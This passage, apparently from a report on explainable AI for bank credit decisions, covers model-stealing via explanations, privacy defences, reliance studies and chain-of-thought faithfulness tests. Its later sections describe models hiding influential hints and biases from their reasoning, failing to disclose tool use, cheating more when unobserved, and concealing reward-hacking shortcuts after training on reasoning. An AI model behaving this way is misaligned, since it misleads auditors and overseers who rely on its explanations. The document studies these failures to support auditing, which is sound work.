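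*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports copies of random forests, trained on data about reoffending, that gave the same output as the originals for every input. But the attack requires a service that returns the closest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely offer this.

Magara and colleagues found less danger in the default output of LIME and SHAP. On six data sets and five types of model, knowing which features LIME or SHAP ranked highest gave an attacker no systematic advantage. LIME also returns the range it has assigned to each numerical feature, and using the ends of these ranges improved copies of the model by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME takes the ranges from its background data, not from the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate much the same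 ones.

To demonstrate this, Magara and colleagues built an attack that used no explanations. On models with continuous features, its copies agreed with the original model 16.3 percentage points more often than an earlier attack's copies did when the service withheld LIME's ranges, and 7 points more often than they did when the earlier attack had the ranges. A bank therefore can't assume that withholding the ranges will protect its model. The result applies to tabular models, and to an attacker who has similar data, sees the model's probabilities and knows what type of model it is.

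An auditor might also want a copy of the model, to run tests without the bank's cooperation. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) questions whether a copy that agrees closely with the original also behaves like it, including in its fairness. As with simple imitations of a model, high average agreement can hide many errors about a small group, such as recent immigrants, which would make the copy useless for finding out how the bank treats them.

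ETSI responds to the threat with the cryptographic principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. It wants AI systems to be open and secure in the same way, but accepts that the methods are still under study. The comparison seems optimistic, because every output of a model reveals something about the model, while a good cipher's output reveals practically nothing about the key.

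### What the defences cost

For explanation methods without settings, Ben Hmida and colleagues capped large contributions, set small ones to zero and added random noise. In their summary, they report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95% across all 15 methods, though some scores in the table fell further. They also report an average "utility" loss of at most 3.3%.

That figure measures utility as stability under small changes to the input, not faithfulness to the model. Even an explanation that ignores the model can be stable. In one test, adding noise to gradient maps improved this measure by 88%, although random noise can't make an explanation describe the model better. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered infidelity, which tests an explanation against the model, but rejected it because its values varied too much between methods. The loss in faithfulness is therefore unknown.

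Adding noise to contributions or capping them could make credit letters much less accurate. In the earlier examples with the linear score, income and credit history contributed −10 and −3 in one comparison, and −8 and −9 in another. If the bank added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each number, the order of the first pair would reverse in about 11% of letters, and the order of the second in about 43%. Capping contributions at −5 instead would turn the second pair into a tie. Neither defence changes the model, so many applicants would get the wrong main reason for a decision the bank could have explained correctly.

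The bank could also give less detailed answers, for example by naming income without giving a number. The answer would still give the right reason, but an auditor would have less to test. Ben Hmida and colleagues found a similar trade-off with images, where dividing the picture into fewer regions made SHAP more private but less useful by their measure.

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against attackers who infer sensitive traits from explanations: synthetic training data, private training and added noise. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model remained useful and its explanations kept their quality.

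Private training usually relies on differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. Oksuz and colleagues note that explanations computed only from such a model can't weaken this guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't prevent someone from copying the model or protect a new applicant from someone who reads her letter. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that the noise can also make explanations less faithful, and cites a study that found severe deterioration across many types of model and data. If the provider applies differential privacy to the explanations instead, two requests about the same application will produce different explanations, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign of an unstable method.

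*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) measures how many features a private model's explanations share with an ordinary model's. The overlap grew with the number of trees and didn't depend on the strength of the privacy protection. A large overlap isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because if the private model relies on different features, a correct explanation has to change too. It is still reassuring for a bank that wants consistent letters.

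Some defences barely work. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues cite, slightly altering image explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. Another defence disguised the model's confidence scores, but attackers could still identify training data from the explanations.

### Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

People who see an AI's recommendation should accept it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviors in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. One group of 20 worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer. The other three groups saw the answer with an explanation written by a language model, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave to each option. The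 AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

When the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 answers), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). These two figures are also the lowest and highest of the four, and comparing the extremes exaggerates differences that may be due to chance.

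The groups also saw different mistakes, because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025, and the probabilities came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. Some errors may therefore have been easier to spot than others. Participants with written explanations accepted the AI's correct answers 84.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the probability group. Out of 200 answers in each group, the written-explanation group got 114 right and the probability group got 121.

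According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was originally titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The researchers changed the title and softened the conclusion in August 2026. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the part about confidence. In it, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, to 3.81, but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

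Explanations did help with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, probabilities and written explanations, but some participants saw explanations by human experts instead. Each group again had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What participants saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
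|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group given the language model's explanations was more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, and even that group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so one is probably a copying error. Separate comparisons between groups confirm the advantage in accuracy.

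One possible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that people could check the explanations of the logic questions. If an explanation says that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can reread the argument to see whether it does. Comparing a written description with a visual pattern takes more effort. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but the studies also used different models and explanations, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

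SmarterArticles describes five maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which the 731 participants seemed to weigh whether an explanation was worth the effort of engaging with it. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with the help of an AI, and some said that comparing its explanations with the evidence helped them spot errors. Participants also reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

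Without such a check, an explanation may simply make people follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants followed the AI's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The effect seemed to fade when the explanations were extremely persuasive.

A refused applicant can check only part of her letter. If it says the bank counted two years of credit history and she has six, she can spot the mistake, which she couldn't do if it said only "length of credit history". But she can't tell from the letter whether credit history was the main reason. The trials don't show whether the explanations were faithful either. They tested whether people reached the right answer, and a reason that a language model made up afterwards could still help someone solve a logic question.

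### How much to release, and to whom

Auditors and people trying to copy a model both want exact explanations, the settings used to produce them and unlimited queries. Sokol and Flach's fact sheet includes a question about how many explanations someone would need to copy the model, but providers also have to decide who gets which details.

| Option | Who gets what | What people can check | Main remaining risk |
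|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone gets the method, its settings and detailed explanations | Anyone can test any explanation, if the model is also open to queries | Copying, and exposure of training data |
| Tiered access | Applicants get their reasons and the values used; auditors get the rest | Auditors can test explanations, and applicants can correct their data | Stolen letters or audit files, and a public that has to trust the auditors |
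| Summary release | The public gets test results or a simple imitation of the model | Overall quality, but no individual letter | Exposure of training data through the imitation |

Full release suits a provider that has no reason to keep its model secret, but an interpretable model can still reveal information about its training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which attackers identified training records more successfully from interpretable models, and from simple imitations of complex models, than from the complex models themselves. This is a possible drawback of Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models, although a formula with only two weights can memorise very little about any individual.

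The same finding is a reason not to publish a simple imitation as a summary, especially since the bank can't take it back. Publishing test results, such as the share of letters that failed a check in each group of applicants, is safer as long as no group is tiny. These results let the public judge the bank, but they don't tell a refused applicant anything about her own case.

Tiered access seems best for credit. ETSI expects high-risk systems to be fully open "at least to the assessors", and the EU's Court of Justice uses a similar arrangement for trade secrets. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* recommends role-based access, query limits and monitoring. But Oksuz and colleagues class access control as a proposal that hasn't been directly tested, and restricting explanations doesn't stop attackers who can derive their own explanations from the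 model's outputs. Query limits can also obstruct an audit. At 100 queries a day, testing the 2,555 pairs of applications in Le Merrer and Trédan's estimate would take more than seven weeks, so auditors would need an exemption.

If the bank adds noise to its explanations to protect privacy, the auditor should test the letters applicants received, not the more accurate explanations from before the bank added the noise. The auditor also needs the random seed used to generate the noise, to tell the noise from an error. The bank must not publish that seed, because anyone who has it can subtract the noise.

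## Experiments on language models that explain themselves

If the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application, decides on it and writes the letter, the same network makes the decision and explains it. An auditor then can't hold the model fixed and test the explanation mechanism by itself, as they could with SHAP or a language model that explains another system. A self-explanation also has no reference profile or number of samples to disclose, and the auditor must rely on the system under investigation to write it.

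The timing of the explanation also matters, because language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If the model writes "refused" before giving reasons, those reasons can't have influenced the decision and can be shaped by it. Even if the applicant's postcode tipped the decision, the model could still write a sensible paragraph about low income, since lenders often give that reason.

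### Reasons, reasoning and summaries

A bank that promises to show "the AI's reasoning" could mean any of three texts. The first is the reason stated in the answer. The second is the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. The third is a summary of the chain of thought, which some products show instead of the original.

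Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer, but doesn't have to. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

A model's answer can leave out most of what its reasoning contains. Young planted hints in questions for 12 reasoning models and searched their outputs for words that referred to the hints. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models recognise the hints in their reasoning but suppress them in their answers. However, the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some may have left out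 the hint because they were asked only for a letter. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the mentions.

Users can easily misread what providers tell them about whether they are seeing a model's original reasoning or a summary. Google Cloud's documentation describes "thinking levels" for Gemini models, such as low, medium and high, which control how much the model reasons, not which version of the reasoning a user sees. A developer's forum post about an older model, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, quotes text that appeared after the developer turned on a setting called "includeThoughts". Asked for the capital of France, the model was apparently thinking "Seriously? That's basic geography." The developer calls this text a summary, but a user could easily mistake it for the original reasoning because the setting's name refers to thoughts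 and the text reads like a private train of thought.

Few outsiders can compare a model's original reasoning with a summary of it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used summaries for most of their tests on closed models, whose weights are secret, and the original reasoning for models with public weights. According to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with a researcher at Apollo Research who has read the unsummarised reasoning of the leading laboratories' models, almost nobody else does so.

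If a summary doesn't mention the postcode, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or it may have been cut from the summary. An auditor who has only the summary can't tell which. The provider should therefore label each text it shows and give the auditor the original reasoning, even if applicants see a summary.

### Adding a cue that changes the answer

In the best-known test of self-explanations, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

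Young's version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint cites a Stanford professor, and another claims to reveal the answer key.
3. The hint counts as influential only if the model's answer changed and the new answer is the one in the hint.
4. For those cases, a separate language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

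In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to measure how often two reasoning models acknowledged in their reasoning a hint that had influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign of honesty.

Young used the same six categories with 498 questions. The table gives the results for five of the 12 models under two methods of judging the reasoning. The looser method accepts any reasoning that contains certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sends the rest to a panel of three language models.

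| Model | Acknowledged the hint, looser method | Acknowledged the hint, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the stricter judge but 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judges used different criteria. Readers therefore learn very little from a single rate if the provider doesn't also report the hints and the judge's instructions.

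The choice of judge matters most for the hint about the professor. Under the looser method, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. A model might mention that a professor believes the answer is B but give only the chemistry as its reason for choosing B. For a refused applicant, the stricter standard seems right, because she could read a passing mention of her postcode without learning that it decided her case.

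The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a hint claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Some of those cases may not be failures, because a model can change its answer for unrelated reasons and happen to pick the hinted option. Another of the six hints only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and the model switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If the hint about the earlier conversation had produced as many accidental matches, they would make up 186 of its 650 cases, and the rate for the other 464 would be about 50%. Repeating the question several times without the hint would show how often the model switches to the hinted option by chance.

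### Influences that newer models don't mention

The test works only if models follow the hints, and newer ones often ignore them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran 1,500 trials with biased prompts on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias in 75% of trials and GPT-4o's in 13%. But the bias turned a right answer wrong in only 18 of Claude's trials and 19 of GPT-4o's. The reasoning acknowledged the bias in 10 of those 18 and 4 of those 19, but there are too few such trials for a firm comparison. The 75% and 13% figures mostly measure how often the models remark on a bias that had no effect on them.

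Betley and colleagues avoided this problem by testing influences that come from the models' own preferences. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. They will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. The true number of spots is the same in both, so a consistent difference between the estimates means that the donation influenced them.

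Most models showed some bias but wrote about it differently. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 could secure the good donation by estimating less than 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while Claude repeatedly said it would ignore the bet and be honest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead wrote that it should aim for a number high enough to support the good cause. A reader would probably trust Claude's estimate but would know not to trust Qwen's.

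Claude models also favoured their maker, Anthropic. When a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. It usually didn't disclose this influence, although Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest. GPT models showed no such bias, which could mean they are more honest or that they have no preference to hide. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

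An auditor could run the same kind of test on the bank's language model by changing something irrelevant in an application, such as whether the applicant works for the company that made the model. The auditor would need many answers to each version. They could then establish that the model favours some applicants and that its explanations don't mention this, but not which refusals would otherwise have been approvals.

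Betley and colleagues had AI coding agents grade texts that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to texts labelled with the names of more capable models, and mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores. An auditor who uses a language model to grade the bank's explanations should therefore remove anything that identifies their source.

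Files that a model looks up can also influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as browsing history, from which they had to infer the preference. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or as a search result.

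They used a demanding standard, under which the reasoning must record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If $F$ is the share of answers that agree with the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that agree silently is

$$F(1-V)$$

For example, if 50% of answers agree with the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, 20% of all answers agree with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

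All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a search, and also when they had to infer the preference. Silent agreement was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for evidence from a search than for evidence in the user's message. Instructing the models to name the source of everything relevant narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent agreement became more common for evidence in the user's message.

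Some of the explanations that don't mention an influence may be accurate, because an answer can agree with the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model didn't commit to a position without the evidence. But if search results influence models less than the user does, more of the remaining agreement will be accidental. The study is still a good reason to test the bank's model with cues in the credit file as well as in the prompt, since the file could contain an old note in which a loan officer wrote "I never trust restaurant owners."

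Gema and colleagues also tested whether a language model acting as a monitor could detect tailored answers from the transcript. They measured how often it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the reasoning included, a recent monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73. Reading the reasoning added at most 0.019 to the score and had no clear benefit when the evidence came from a search.

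*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose an influence planted in their reasoning. The researchers insert a passage into the reasoning that tells the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some passages give a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name, and others declare hatred of humans. This is another test with a known answer, because the researchers wrote part of the reasoning themselves. As the title indicates, the models followed the inserted reasoning but didn't disclose it.

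For models that carry out tasks, a record of their actions can sometimes replace an experiment. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had GPT-6 Astra play chess after telling it that the test measured "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang argues that "your ability" might reasonably include available tools, and the model did not use the program in five further attempts with a definition that excluded them. That is a fair defence of using the program, but someone who read only the final output would still have misunderstood how the model played.

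peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a more direct contradiction. Claude Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used certain numbers, but the numbers in its code were slightly different, and the difference mattered. In the same tentative experiments, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. A model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested might also explain itself better, so an auditor's test applications should look like real ones.

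### Predicting the answer to a related question

All these experiments test whether the explanation leaves something out. The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures how much the explanation helps to predict the model's other decisions. For example, a model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another language model, the predictor, is then given a patient who differs in one or two features and predicts what the first model will decide, once without the explanation and once with it.

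If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. A score of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they mislead.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real data on health, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every model's explanations improved accuracy when averaged over five predictors. The scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning instead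 of their stated explanations.

Average scores differed widely between subjects, with 42.8% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Explanations misled all five predictors in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6% to 9% for the leading models. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

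A higher score doesn't prove that a model is reporting its own reasons, because any sensible account of heart disease might help the predictor. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
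| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every model family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which counts against the view that they have no special access to how they reach their answers. But the advantage is small, since explanations from another model achieved between 88% and 95% of the same score. Most of the benefit therefore comes from things an outsider could have written. If the bank's letters help people predict its decisions, that may be largely because most lenders consider the same things.

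### How both results can be true

Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant, and the letter gives low income and a short credit history as the reasons. An observer correctly predicts the model's decisions on 70 of 100 similar applications without the letter and on 80 with it, for a score of 33%. But the model also refuses applicants whose files contain a negative remark by a loan officer, and such a remark decides 5 of the 100 cases. If the letters never mention the remark, they score zero in a hint experiment that uses such remarks.

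Conversely, a letter that lists every item in the file, including the remark, would count as mentioning the cue but might not help anyone predict anything. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures had a similar weakness, since naming every item on the form gave a perfect result.

The two kinds of experiment also draw on different cases. A hint experiment counts only answers that the hint changed, so the 25% rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints applies to those answers and not to all its explanations. The prediction test uses ordinary cases without planted cues, in which the stated factors often matter. In its data on income, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more likely, but changing education or occupation did. The researchers conclude that most failures occur because complicated criteria are hard to describe, not because of attempts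 to hide social bias. They leave open whether this would hold for a model with a reason to hide something.

An auditor who suspects that the bank uses a particular factor should plant that factor and check whether the letters omit it. To find out whether the reasons in the letters are informative, the auditor should use the prediction test. A good prediction score alone does not rule out a hidden influence on a small group of applicants.

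### When training acts on the reasoning

The results of all these tests can change if a developer trains the model on its written reasoning. Developers often improve models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. A developer can catch the shortcut if the model mentions it in its reasoning, and may then be tempted to penalise such reasoning.

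Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on a model's reasoning by analysing an existing training run. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

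Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts increased by 26%, it would take 126 in the same batch at the end and not mention 46. The number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating more and concealing about four times as many shortcuts.

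This was a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But when Google did a similar run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The result fits a rule that Long discusses in a post about reasoning models. Under this rule, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls "The Most Forbidden Technique," developers should train on a model's final output and never on the method they use to check what the model is doing, because otherwise the model learns to defeat the check.

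Providers should therefore disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text. Suppose two banks each report that their model's reasoning mentions postcode in 2% of refusals. One bank's supplier penalised any mention of postcode during training, while the other's neither rewarded nor penalised the reasoning. The 2% is some evidence that the second model rarely uses postcode, but almost no evidence that the first rarely does. An auditor can't tell the two cases apart by reading the reasoning. Changing the postcode and rerunning each model would show whether it affects the decision, but an auditor who trusted the reasoning might never run that test.

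A provider could truthfully deny any such training and still have a model that does not reveal its reasons. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer alone can affect both. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when models learned to exploit hints through training on results, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The auditor still has to test the model, because a truthful denial rules out only one known cause of undisclosed reasons.

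Another objection is that some training on reasoning is harmless or even useful. For example, a developer might reward reasoning for staying in one language. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests rewarding explanations for helping others predict the model's behaviour. A yes-or-no disclosure would not distinguish these from training that teaches a model to hide its shortcuts, so the provider should describe what the training rewarded or penalised. If the training rewarded a high score in the prediction test, the auditor should put more weight on other tests. If it penalised false reports, the auditor needs to know how the developer chose which reports to check, because the game described by Zhang and colleagues rewards silence under some rules.

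A provider that builds on another company's model may not know how that company trained it. The provider could still disclose that it doesn't know, and measure the share of silent shortcuts before and after its own training. This information would reveal little about how to copy the model, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor.

A bank's disclosure might read: "Applicants see the stated reason. The auditor also gets the original reasoning. In training, the supplier penalized only answers, except in one run in March. After that run, the share of influences the reasoning didn't mention rose from 10% to 14%." The bank could write the first two sentences itself, but it would need its supplier's cooperation for the rest. The best time to demand that is before signing the contract.
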